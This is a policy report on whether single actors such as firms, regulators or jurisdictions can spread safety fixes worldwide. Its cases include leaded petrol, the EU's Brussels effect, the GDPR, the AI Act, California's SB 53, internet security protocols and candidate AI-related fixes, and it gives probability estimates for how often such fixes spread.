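Tetraethyl lead is an additive that stops petrol from burning unevenly. It also spreads lead through the air, which damages children's brains and contributes to heart disease in adults. The United States banned it in petrol for cars in 1996 and the European Union in 2000. Other manufacturers stopped making it for cars, leaving Innospec, an American company with a factory in Ellesmere Port, England, as the last producer.

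Innospec could have ended most of the world's remaining use of leaded petrol by closing its lead additive business. Refineries would have had to switch once their stocks ran out. Instead, Innospec kept selling to any country that still allowed the additive. More than 100 countries did in 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme began a campaign against it. The campaign had to persuade governments one at a time, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

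Innospec also bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to slow the process down. In 2010 it pleaded guilty in American and British courts and agreed to pay about $40 million. The bribes helped keep the Indonesian government buying the additive and helped ensure that a competitor's lead-free alternative failed a field test in Iraq.

Being the only supplier gave Innospec more reason to continue, because customers of the competitors that had left the market had nobody else to buy from. Anyone who asked who pays and who gains could have predicted this, since the people who breathed the fumes paid Innospec nothing.

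Innospec had more revenue at stake than the other companies because the fix was to stop selling its product. Google loses no sales by patching Chrome, and it might lose users if it didn't. A DNA company loses very little by refusing a dangerous order, although it also spends money on false alarms. Nvidia falls between the DNA company and Innospec. It gets paid for a chip when the first buyer takes delivery, whether or not somebody later smuggles that chip to China, so an effective location check could cost it some sales.

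Suppose a supplier makes a yearly profit of 100, and making its product safer would cost 1 a year. If the change also drives away customers who bring in 0.1 of profit, the supplier needs only 1.1 in goodwill, avoided lawsuits or retained customers to break even. If those customers bring in 20, it needs 21. Few suppliers would gain that much, so most will make the change only if someone else imposes a fine, offers a payment or sets a rule that also binds competitors.

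Governments could have paid Innospec to close the business, but that alone might not have ended leaded petrol. The case for a buyout was that the additive earned a modest amount by then, while the United Nations credits the end of leaded petrol with preventing more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. Another company could have started production as long as countries were still buying, because the chemistry is a century old and well known. Refineries in those countries also needed equipment to make unleaded petrol of the same quality, which a buyout would not have provided. National bans were slow, but each one took away customers that a new supplier would have needed.

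## Relying on one jurisdiction's rules to spread

The campaign against leaded petrol had to persuade each government separately, but some rules change products sold in other countries without a campaign there. EU law has required a USB-C charging port on new phones since December 2024. By then, Apple was already putting one on its new iPhones everywhere, including in countries without such a rule.

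A rule can spread because firms sell one version of a product worldwide, built to meet the strictest rule they face, or because other governments copy the law. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call the first the de facto effect and the second the de jure effect. A worldwide version reaches customers quickly, but the firm can drop it later, and local competitors that don't export don't have to match it. A copied law covers those competitors too, but it takes years and does little unless the government that copied it enforces it.

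### California's cars and Bradford's conditions

In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel described how California's strict limits on car emissions had prompted other states to tighten theirs, which he called the California effect. Perkins and Neumayer found signs of it between countries in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (2012). Developing countries that exported cars and parts to stricter markets tended to have stricter limits at home. But in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) looked at spending on pollution control in general from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". The two results are compatible because carmakers sell the same models in many states, whereas a steelworks in Ohio doesn't gain customers in California by filtering its smoke.

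Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can spread its rules without other countries' cooperation. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect*, an article about Bradford's work, contrasts this with treaties, which need agreement, and with sanctions, which need threats. Bradford gives five conditions:

1. The jurisdiction has a large market, so firms would rather comply than lose its customers.
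2. It has regulatory capacity, which *Even Giants* (2022) defines as the ability to formulate, monitor and enforce rules.
3. Its rules are stricter than other places' rules.
4. The rules apply to something that can't move away. Consumers stay where they are, while investors can take their money to another country.
5. Firms would find it costly to make different versions for different markets.

A large market seems to achieve little without regulatory capacity. National deadlines for post-quantum encryption, for example, have so far had no visible effect on owners who manage their own sites.

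The fifth condition determines whether a firm that complies at home also complies abroad. Suppose a firm earns 20 in the EU and 80 elsewhere. A new EU rule costs *F* to meet, and selling the compliant version reduces earnings by a share *v* in each market where the firm sells it. Keeping a second version for other markets costs *D*. The firm earns 80 if it leaves the EU, 100(1 − *v*) − *F* if it sells one compliant version everywhere, and 20(1 − *v*) + 80 − *F* − *D* if it sells separate versions. Selling one version is more profitable than selling two when 80*v* is less than *D*.

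| Invented example | *v* | *F* | *D* | Leave the EU | One version | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New charging port | 1% | 3 | 5 | 80 | 96 | 91.8 |
| Limit on tracking for ads | 10% | 3 | 1 | 80 | 87 | 94 |
| Very costly tests of an AI model | 1% | 25 | 5 | 80 | 74 | 69.8 |

The size of the EU market keeps the firm from leaving, but it doesn't make it comply elsewhere. A bigger market elsewhere makes spillover less likely. If the firm in the first row earned 800 outside the EU, a worldwide port would cost it 8 there, so it would pay 5 to keep two versions instead.

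### Apple's change of port

Phone makers, including Apple, agreed to a common charger in 2009, but the agreement was voluntary and Apple could satisfy it with an adapter. A law the EU adopted in 2022 required phones to have a USB-C port. Apple had opposed the rule, but that October its head of marketing, Greg Joswiak, said the company would have to comply. Apple released the iPhone 15 with USB-C worldwide in September 2023, 15 months before the law's deadline.

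Apple could have sold iPhones with USB-C in Europe and kept its own Lightning port elsewhere. It already varied its hardware by country. The iPhone 14, for example, had a SIM card slot in Europe but not in the United States. Apple probably saw little point in keeping Lightning for other markets, because it already used USB-C on its laptops and most of its tablets. For the same reason, it might have switched eventually without the law, so the law may have affected the timing more than the outcome.

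Apple did treat Europe differently where doing so was cheap. It stopped selling older Lightning iPhones in the EU in December 2024 but kept selling them in the United States until February 2025. In October 2025 it sold a new MacBook Pro without a charger in Europe and with one in the United States. It also did not give American iPhone users the choice of app stores that the EU's Digital Markets Act requires.

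### How websites treat visitors outside the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It raised the maximum fine from €600,000 or less, depending on the country, to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It covers websites in the EU and foreign websites that serve people there. It doesn't cover foreign websites that serve only people outside the EU, so any change on those sites would be spillover.

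Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect until six months after. They counted how many other companies' domains each site contacted and how many of those set cookies.

| Website and audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Immediate change in outside domains | Change in those setting cookies |
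|---|---|---|---|
| EU site, EU audience | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU site, other audience | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Foreign site, EU audience | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Foreign site, other audience | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The exempt sites changed less than a third as much as the sites in the first row, and the change didn't last. By mid-November 2018 they were contacting far more outside domains than just before the law took effect. Even the initial drop may overstate how willingly they complied, because the law's reach was unclear and some owners may have thought it covered them. Peukert and colleagues also had no unaffected group of websites for comparison. The law may also have strengthened Google, already a dominant supplier, because it lost fewer requests than its rivals and its market share rose slightly.

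Researchers disagree about how often websites treat users differently depending on their location. *The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices* (2019) tested 1,500 European, American and Canadian sites from 18 countries. Sites generally showed everyone the same notices, but .com sites showed EU visitors different ones. Frankenreiter, a legal scholar who followed American online services for two years from November 2017, found that most gave EU consumers more protection than American consumers. Google and Facebook introduced new privacy policies worldwide, but ProMarket, summarizing the study, noted that they were outliers and had worded the policies so that some of the most important rights applied only in the EU.

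Two studies found less tracking of visitors in the EU than of visitors elsewhere. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) visited the same 525 popular sites from several countries and found that visits from inside the EU produced 50.5% fewer connections to trackers than visits from outside. The average site contacted 4.2 trackers when the visitor was in Germany and 11.7 when the visitor was in California. *RegTrack* (2026) loaded 743 sites at the same time from eight places. Sites with no visible cookie banner contacted 8 to 10 advertising and tracking domains when loaded from the EU, compared with 37 to 58 when loaded from elsewhere.

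A cookie notice costs almost nothing to show to everyone, while tracking earns money from every visitor, so it makes sense that notices have spread further than limits on tracking. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* calls EU law mainly a "Brussels shield", because it protects people in Europe but not most people elsewhere. These comparisons show that many sites now treat visitors differently depending on where they are. But they would miss any reduction in tracking that a site made for all its users, so they don't show how much Americans would be tracked if the GDPR had never existed.

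### What copied laws are worth

The GDPR had more success with governments. California passed a similar privacy law, and China's 2021 law gives people comparable protection from companies, though not from the state. Siegmann and Anderljung write that a government may copy an EU rule because it admires the original, wants easier trade with the EU, or faces EU pressure in negotiations. Multinational firms that already comply may also lobby for the rule at home so that local rivals bear the same cost. This kind of lobbying is common for American rules, but Siegmann and Anderljung knew of only one EU regulation that had spread that way, a scheme for environmental management.

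Counting the countries that copy a rule can overstate what the copying achieves. More than a dozen countries borrowed from the EU's 1985 directive on liability for faulty products, which had led to little litigation even in Europe.

### The forecast for the EU AI Act

In August 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that parts of it would spread, both because firms would sell products that followed EU rules elsewhere and because other governments would copy the rules. They thought the EU met most of the conditions for spillover, because it had a large market served by multinational firms, experienced regulators and probably the strictest rules. The cost of making a separate version for the EU was less certain, because it depended on when in development a firm would have to split the product.

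A chatbot's maker can limit the notice "you are talking to an AI" to users in the EU, but a rule about training data is harder to confine, because the developer might have to train a second model. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected notices to spread only weakly. They also expected bans to spread little, since a firm can stop selling a banned product in the EU and keep selling it elsewhere. They were most confident that rules would spread for some of the systems the Act calls high-risk, such as medical devices and software that manages workers. The Commission estimated that the requirements would add 6–10% to the cost of developing high-risk systems, and a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%.

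More than four years later, the rules with the strongest forecast still don't apply. The EU adopted the final Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 with a law called the AI Omnibus. The start date for enforcement below comes from Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026), and the other dates come from FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and the European Commission's *AI Act*.

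| Part of the Act | Expected spread through products | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Likely for some | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
| General-purpose models | Possible, if compliance needs deep changes | Rules for new models since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026, older models exempt until August 2027 |
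| Notices and labels | Weak | In force since August 2026, with older systems given until December 2 to mark AI-generated content |
| Banned uses | Little | Eight bans in force since February 2025, and a ninth, on apps that undress people, since this month |

The ban on undressing apps will be an early test of the prediction about bans, because an app store can remove such an app everywhere or only in Europe.

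When the Council, which represents the EU's governments, approved the delay in June, it said the change would make Europe more competitive (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU mainly gave itself more time. If that is right, most of the requirements that could spread are still in the law, but firms have little reason to build them into products yet.

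General-purpose models, which developers can adapt to many tasks, give better evidence because the EU's rules for them already apply. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories to that chapter must write down how they will assess and limit severe risks. A developer usually tests a model once before releasing it in many countries, so customers outside the EU may benefit from tests done for the EU. But several signatories had published such safety plans before the code existed, so their behaviour is weak evidence of a Brussels effect.

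Some companies have kept AI products out of Europe, at least for a while. In 2024 Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that can interpret images excluded people living in the EU and companies based there. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU about five months after releasing them in the United States. Meta's dispute with European regulators was largely about using personal data for training, and Apple cited the Digital Markets Act. Neither company mainly blamed the AI Act, but developers face all these laws together, so the AI Act could keep a product out of Europe when the others had already made the decision close.

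Governments have copied the EU's AI Act selectively. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" systems much like the EU's high-risk one, but its largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is too small to make a multinational firm redesign a product. Fines under the EU's Act can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Japan's 2025 law to promote AI contains no fines.

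### California's law and the attempts to override it

California is better placed than most jurisdictions to be a chokepoint for AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered there. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain, when they release a model, how they assessed those risks. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

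A rule that makes a company publish something spreads almost automatically, because the company can't publish a safety plan for Californians alone. The plan may still be weak, since California's law mostly requires developers to describe and follow safeguards they choose themselves. Other states have also begun to copy the law. New York's governor signed a frontier-AI law in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's.

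That same month President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some funding from states that passed them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months later that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

Congress could override these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a newer proposal, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing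 laws "targeting the development of AI models." That wording would probably cover SB 53.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that three senators were negotiating a different bill in September but had not published its text. It would also override state laws, but it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block an unsafe model, subject to a court challenge. Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) judged that Congress was unlikely to act on the dangers of AI before the November elections. SB 53 therefore remains in force, but its future is uncertain.

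The same fight took place over cars. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles. The first proposals covered all 50 states, but California's representatives persuaded their colleagues to exempt the state, according to the National Academies. Without that exemption, carmakers would have had no stricter Californian standard to meet. The exemption still depends on the federal government. In June 2025 Congress and the president revoked federal permission for several of California's newer vehicle rules, and California sued.

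A federal override wouldn't necessarily be bad for safety. The Senate draft, as Stan describes it, would give the federal government a power over models that SB 53 doesn't give California. The danger in relying on a state rule is that an override could replace it with a weaker one or none at all.

### Whether large markets still set the standard

People who expect large markets to set global AI standards can point to the developers that signed the EU's code, to Korea's borrowed categories and to New York's version of SB 53. Training a frontier model is so expensive that few developers would want to train a separate one for each market. Hardly any would give up the EU or California.

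Others think competition between governments weakens this effect. The EU delayed its most demanding rules because it feared falling behind, Korea and Japan chose small fines or none, and the White House has treated state regulation as an obstacle. On this view, a government that expects others to be lenient becomes more lenient itself, and soon no government has rules strict enough to spread.

The requirements that have spread so far are mostly for paperwork and testing, which cost a developer little outside the market that demanded them. Requirements that would make a product less profitable or less capable have mostly not spread beyond the jurisdiction that imposed them, or have not yet taken effect. A fix that relies on one jurisdiction's rules spreading is therefore more likely to work if developers have to build it in before training ends, and if it doesn't make the model less attractive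 to customers elsewhere.

Better evidence should be available after December 2027, when the EU's rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software take effect. Researchers could buy the same product in Germany and Texas and check whether both versions keep the required records and let a person overrule the software. If the Texan version lacks these features, firms are splitting their products as websites did after the GDPR. It would help to record the Texan version's features before the rules take effect, to avoid crediting the EU for features that were already there.

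Researchers could start studying now whether the EU's rule for general-purpose models spreads, because the two laws have different thresholds. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. A model between the two thresholds faces the EU's stricter tests if released in Europe, but not SB 53. If developers test such models just as thoroughly when they don't plan to release them in Europe, the EU's rule has either become their normal practice or matches what they would have done anyway. Comparing their tests from before and after August 2025 would help show which. If they skip the tests for those models, the EU's standard hasn't spread beyond Europe.

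## Estimating how many AI-made fixes could spread this way

A single decision could probably spread about one in five kinds of fix made by AI, or for AI, to most of the places that need it within five years. This is this report's own estimate, and a figure between one in ten and one in three would be defensible. It starts from ten earlier internet fixes, followed by a review of twelve that AI might help produce or that would make AI safer.

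### The record of ten internet fixes

Six of the ten have spread widely or are spreading fast: HTTPS, the removal of SHA-1, Certificate Transparency, TLS 1.3, post-quantum key exchange and email sender authentication. The other four have spread slowly: DNSSEC, IPv6, the filtering of forged source addresses, and route-origin validation, in which networks reject false claims about where internet addresses belong.

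In June 2026, Helme tried to load the million most popular websites and got a response from 819,002 (*Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, 2026). Most of the website figures below are shares of those 819,002 sites. The last two rows count networks. Wang, Li and colleagues tested for forged addresses in January 2026 (*Source Address Validation Deployment Status*, 2026). Li, Xu and Chung have tested route filtering since May 2025 (*RScope (or RoVista+)*).

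| Fix | Adoption | Did one actor drive it? |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 80% of sites redirect visitors to it | No, browser makers, Let's Encrypt and hosting companies all did |
| Removal of SHA-1 | Complete in major browsers | Largely, Microsoft set the first binding date |
| Certificate Transparency | 99.9% of the certificates on these sites | Yes, Google |
| TLS 1.3 | 70% of sites | No, a few large providers did much of it |
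| Post-quantum key exchange | 44% of sites | No, but two providers account for most of it |
| Email sender authentication | 49% of sites publish a DMARC policy, 24% ask recipients to act on it | Google and Yahoo drove publication only |
| DNSSEC | 9% of sites | No |
| IPv6 | 42% of sites | No |
| Filtering of forged addresses | 11% of tested IPv4 networks | No |
| Route-origin validation | 13% of tested networks have protection, 5% filter for themselves | No, but large networks protect their customers |

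On a strict count, one actor drove two of the ten cases. A looser count, which includes cases driven mostly by a few organisations, gives six. TLS 1.3 belongs in the looser group because browser and encryption-library makers also had to support it. The IETF, which publishes the standard, credits much of its spread to existing libraries adding it.

Certificate Transparency is the clearest success for a single actor. Certificate authorities (CAs) enter the certificates they issue in public logs that nobody can edit undetected, so a bank can find out if a CA has given somebody else a certificate for the bank's domain name. Google phased in the requirement, as its *Certificate Transparency* explains. From January 2015, Chrome gave Extended Validation certificates, which name a site's legal owner, special status only if the CA had logged them. Google required Symantec to log all new certificates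 from June 2016, and every public CA to log those issued after April 30, 2018. Chrome blocks sites that don't comply.

CAs nearly always put the proof of logging inside the certificate, so most site owners did nothing. Firefox began enforcing the rule on desktop computers only in February 2025. By then, a site that worked in Chrome and Safari needed no changes, according to *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (Keeler, 2025). Google's decision had therefore changed what CAs did long before Mozilla enforced the rule.

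Post-quantum key exchange also seems to last once providers make it the default. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found no domain that went back to the older methods after switching. But each provider reached only its own customers, so the strict count excludes this case.

Google and Yahoo required email senders to have a DMARC record, and many did no more than that. In July 2026, *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) found a record on 458,467 popular domains, but only 46.9% of those fully enforced a policy. The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, requests no action from recipients and no reports. The two largest mail hosts, Google and Microsoft, could probably ask for more now. They receive mail for 38.6% of popular domains that accept it, and the share of domains running their own mail server has halved since 2016, to 22.4%.

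### Where nobody could set the rule

DNSSEC works only if domain owners sign their directory records and the servers that look up addresses for users check the signatures. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) puts checking at 36% and signing at 7% in 2025. An internet provider can turn on checking for all its customers by choosing a different lookup server, whereas signing is up to each domain's operator, as CircleID points out.

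ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, may be a chokepoint for signing that nobody has used yet. In some country domains, including Switzerland's and Sweden's, the registry or the company that sold the domain automatically installs a new signing key after the domain's DNS operator publishes it. Generic domains such as .com need ICANN's approval to do the same. Since .com has 42% of all domains, raising its signing rate from 7% to 50% would lift the worldwide rate to about 25%. Even with ICANN's approval, DNS operators would still have to turn signing on.

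IPv6 has no comparable chokepoint. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users connecting over IPv6 passed 50% on March 28, 2026, 18 years after Google began measuring it. The share was 73% in France and 10% in Spain, which suggests that internet providers are moving at their own pace. A large website could refuse connections over the older system, IPv4, but it would lose about half its visitors.

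Filtering forged addresses has the worst incentives of the four. An attacker who puts a false source address on a message can hide or trick other machines into flooding a victim with replies. The attacker's own network could block these messages, but according to CAIDA, an American internet research centre, this mainly helps other networks. MANRS, a voluntary routing-security scheme, recommends the filter, but only 1.6% of networks take part in the scheme. *Martians Among Us* (2025) examined 84 sets of measurements and found that a growing number of networks carried traffic whose source addresses should never appear on the public internet.

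The 11% in the table is probably too low, because one of the methods behind it can identify only networks that don't filter. For IPv6, Wang and colleagues had only tests run on volunteers' machines, and the figure was 80.5%. That may be too high, since the volunteers may use better-run networks.

Route-origin validation also needs two groups to act. The holder of a block of addresses signs a statement of which network may announce it, and other networks reject announcements that conflict with the statement. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) reports that signed statements covered 67% of announced routes in June 2026. In China, coverage rose from 4% to 81% in under four months because the national registry published statements for the big internet providers, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. That registry was a chokepoint actor for signing, but it can't make networks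 in other countries reject false routes. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that many operators put off this filtering because they fear blocking legitimate traffic.

Li and colleagues tested which networks filter by announcing a block of addresses they controlled, then giving selected validation servers a statement that made the announcement look unauthorised. A network that lost contact was either filtering or relying on another network that was. In Comcast's case, 94 networks lost contact at the same moment, which suggests Comcast was filtering for the others. Large carriers can therefore act as small chokepoints for their customers, although no carrier covers the whole internet.

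### Why the record flatters chokepoint actors

People remember the rules that worked, so the list of ten leaves out some failures. Helme's crawl found traces of some of them. For example, 654 sites still send an instruction for key pinning, a feature that let a site tell browsers to accept only certain keys, though browsers have since removed it. Adding key pinning, Google's plan to drop third-party cookies and Apple's encryption deadline for apps lowers the strict count from two in ten to two in thirteen, or 15%, and the looser count from 60% to 46%. There are surely more failures that nobody wrote about, and each would lower both figures.

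The sample also has the opposite problem, because the four slow cases were chosen for being slow. Ten hand-picked cases can show that single decisions sometimes work and what helps them work, but can't reliably show how often they do.

Using only internet cases probably causes a larger error. A browser maker can change software on billions of devices remotely, and a researcher can check the result remotely too. But someone has to visit a lamp in a school ceiling or a controller in a power station to change or check it, and such equipment is slow and expensive to replace. Medical products need approval country by country, and patients have to agree to take them. About half of the twelve candidates below involve physical equipment, laboratory work or medicine, so the record of internet fixes overstates their chances of spreading.

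### Twelve candidates

A candidate counts as open if one decision by one actor could bring it to most of the places that need it within about five years. It is partly open if one actor could bring it to a large share of those places but a serious gap would remain. These are the author's judgements.

| Candidate | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software patches, where the supplier updates the product | Open | The supplier can install the fix itself |
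| Replacement cryptography on the web | Open | Root programs can set a date, and providers can change defaults |
| Location checks on AI chips | Open | One US rule could bind Nvidia and its American rivals |
| Memory-safe rewrites | Partly | A supplier can rewrite its own code but not all the shared code it uses |
| Gene-synthesis screening | Partly | Few firms make the software, but some DNA companies don't screen |
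| Provenance marks on images | Partly | Camera makers and AI firms can add marks, but anyone can remove them |
| Misuse filters on hosted models | Partly | A developer can filter all its customers, but they can leave |
| Wastewater monitoring | Partly | A national agency can cover only its own country |
| Hardened grid controllers | Partly | Regulators can require them, but old equipment stays in use |
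| Safer training methods | Partly | Few developers need to adopt them, but outsiders can't easily check |
| Broad-spectrum vaccines | Closed | Countries approve them separately and people choose whether to take them |
| Germicidal far-UVC light | Closed | Owners install it building by building |

Memory-safe rewrites replace code in older languages such as C with code in languages such as Rust, which prevent a common class of security flaw. AI could make these rewrites much cheaper. A browser maker could then ship the new code in an ordinary update, but the maker of a medical device would have to test and approve it again.

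A provenance mark records where an image came from, for instance through a signature that a camera attaches when it takes a photo. A phone maker could turn this on for every new photo. But the mark is of little use if social networks remove it from uploads or don't show it, and a missing mark doesn't prove that an image is fake while most genuine images also lack one.

Far-UVC lamps give off ultraviolet light that inactivates viruses in the air and barely penetrates human skin. No company or agency controls the air in most of the world's buildings. A body that writes building standards could recommend the lamps, but local governments would have to adopt the standard, and it might apply only to new buildings. For a broad-spectrum vaccine, which would protect against a whole family of viruses, the large drug regulators are only a partial chokepoint, because they can keep it off the market but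 can't require people to take it.

Wastewater monitoring is easier because it works without everyone taking part. Laboratories test sewage for genetic traces of disease, and samples from one treatment plant can cover a city without its residents doing anything. A health agency that pays for tests at the largest plants and at international airports might detect an outbreak early enough to help other countries too.

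Three of the twelve are open, but the count could reasonably be from one to six. It falls to two if "software patches" includes open-source projects and devices that seldom get updates, because no single supplier can patch those. It falls to one if location checks also have to cover chips already in use.

The count rises by one for each of these changes:

- Laws in the main markets require every DNA company, and every maker of benchtop DNA machines, to screen.
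- Misuse filters have to cover only the most capable models, and a government can bind all the firms that host them.
- Monitoring in one large country is enough to give the rest of the world a useful warning.

The count includes replacement cryptography only because the table limits it to the web. Caller ID and driving licences would be partly open at best. Hurst adds the keys that device makers use to approve start-up software. These keys can also stay in use for years, and there is no deadline for replacing them.

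### Multiplying the steps

For a fix to spread this way, a suitable actor must exist, be able to enforce the change and be willing to do so, and exit must stay small. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of these four conditions, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are met.

Location checks on AI chips are a useful example because nobody has yet required them. The probabilities below are illustrative.

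| Step | Probability | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| An actor exists | 0.9 | The US government has jurisdiction over the designers of most advanced chips |
| It can enforce the rule | 0.6 | Missing answers would be visible, but smugglers might extract keys |
| It is willing | 0.5 | Congress has considered a bill, but the checks could cost Nvidia sales |
| Exit stays small | 0.5 | Buyers could turn to Huawei or to older chips |

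Multiplying the probabilities of the four steps gives 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 14%, so the plan would probably fail even though each step has at least an even chance of success.

The steps also affect one another. Suppose the government requires chips that shut down unless they have been checked recently. That might raise the chance of effective enforcement from 0.6 to 0.9. But foreign buyers would like such chips even less, so the chance that exit stays small might fall from 0.5 to 0.3. The combined probability would then fall slightly, to about 12%, though an advocate who looked only at enforcement would still choose the harsher rule.

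Replacement cryptography on the web seems much more likely to spread this way, because root programs have spread changes like this before and Google has set a date. If each of the four steps has a 95% chance of success, the overall chance is 81%. The estimate is about the same for patches from a supplier that updates its own product.

The estimate of one in five comes from adding up the chances of success for all twelve candidates. Two candidates at 81%, location checks at 14% and seven partly open candidates at 10% each give about 2.5 expected successes, if the two closed candidates count as zero. The 10% allows for some of the partly open candidates being better than they look. Raising it to 30% gives 3.9 expected successes, or about one in three. Moving patches to the partly open group and giving every candidate in that group 3% gives 1.2, or one in ten.

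The result also depends on counting kinds of fix rather than individual fixes. AI already finds thousands of software flaws, but nobody will produce thousands of broad-spectrum vaccines. If 99 of every 100 AI-made fixes were patches from suppliers that update their own products, about 80 of them would each spread through a single decision, but that number, though accurate, would mostly describe browsers and operating systems.

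### AI developers as chokepoints

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. Each can set a default for all its customers, see the requests that reach its servers and close the accounts of people who break its rules. But each has two close competitors, so it may lose honest customers if its filter annoys them.

A government can reduce that risk by getting the same commitment from everyone. On September 29, 2026, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

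So far the accord has spread procedures rather than any particular fix. It could spread fixes too if the standards named specific safeguards and the auditors had to check for them. An AI-made misuse filter could then reach six companies through one document. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company could presumably refuse a safeguard it found expensive.

The US government can also compel an AI company to act. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this and the government's influence over other releases as licensing in practice, although the executive order that set up the government's testing framework disclaims any licensing requirement.

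The withdrawal is strong evidence that a government can refuse a hosted model, but weaker evidence that it can spread a fix this way, because developers would need to know in advance which safeguards would keep a model on the market. Unclear conditions might make developers more cautious without leading them all to adopt the same protection. A government could also use a power this broad for aims unrelated to safety.

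Open-weight models are the main way around a chokepoint, because a government can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, even if it stops a company from hosting the model. Amazon, which isn't among the six companies, released an open-weight model called Ergo on December 1, 2026. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which the White House accord doesn't bind.

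If open-weight models trail hosted ones by six months, a perfect misuse filter on every hosted model would keep a dangerous ability from most criminals for about six months. That delay could be valuable if software suppliers used it to find and patch the flaws that the new models can exploit. It would help much less against a biological threat if the defence were a vaccine that takes years to develop.

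Exit matters less for safer training methods. Someone who wants help with a crime has good reason to look for a model without filters, but hardly anyone wants a model that deceives its users. The more likely obstacle is that a developer will skip the method because it costs too much or makes the model less capable. A regulator would struggle to notice, since training happens inside the company and the regulator may not be able to tell from the finished model how it was trained.

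Because there are only three to six developers, persuading them one at a time is feasible, especially if the safer training method also makes their models more reliable. The method could therefore spread quickly without a chokepoint actor, in which case the estimate of one in five would not include it.

### Technologies and the risk they remove

The estimate gives each of the twelve candidates equal weight, although some would prevent far more harm than others. Adoption figures for a single fix can also mislead, because they don't measure how much harm it prevents. Helme found 163,114 sites that still send an instruction for a security feature that browsers have removed. Use of the instruction has grown since 2022 even though it protects nobody.

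High adoption can leave most of the risk in place when attackers can choose which networks to use. The Internet Society (2013) published an estimate that about a quarter of networks let out traffic with forged source addresses, and warned that an attacker doesn't need many networks to do damage. If 1,000 networks could each carry an attack, getting 900 of them to filter out forged traffic would still leave 100 to choose from. Attacks might become smaller or easier to trace, but the risk wouldn't fall by 90%.

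Protection can also be broad even when few networks adopt a fix. Only 5% of the networks that Li and colleagues tested filtered false routes themselves. But according to Kentik, such routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because many of the largest networks reject them. In *Beyond the Next Hop*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) traced IPv6 traffic towards addresses with conflicting announcements between April and July 2026. Where a legitimate alternative route existed, fewer than 10% of the traces led only towards the unauthorised network, compared with about a quarter where none did. Many of these announcements were probably honest mistakes, so the figures measure how well filtering works rather than how many attacks it stopped.

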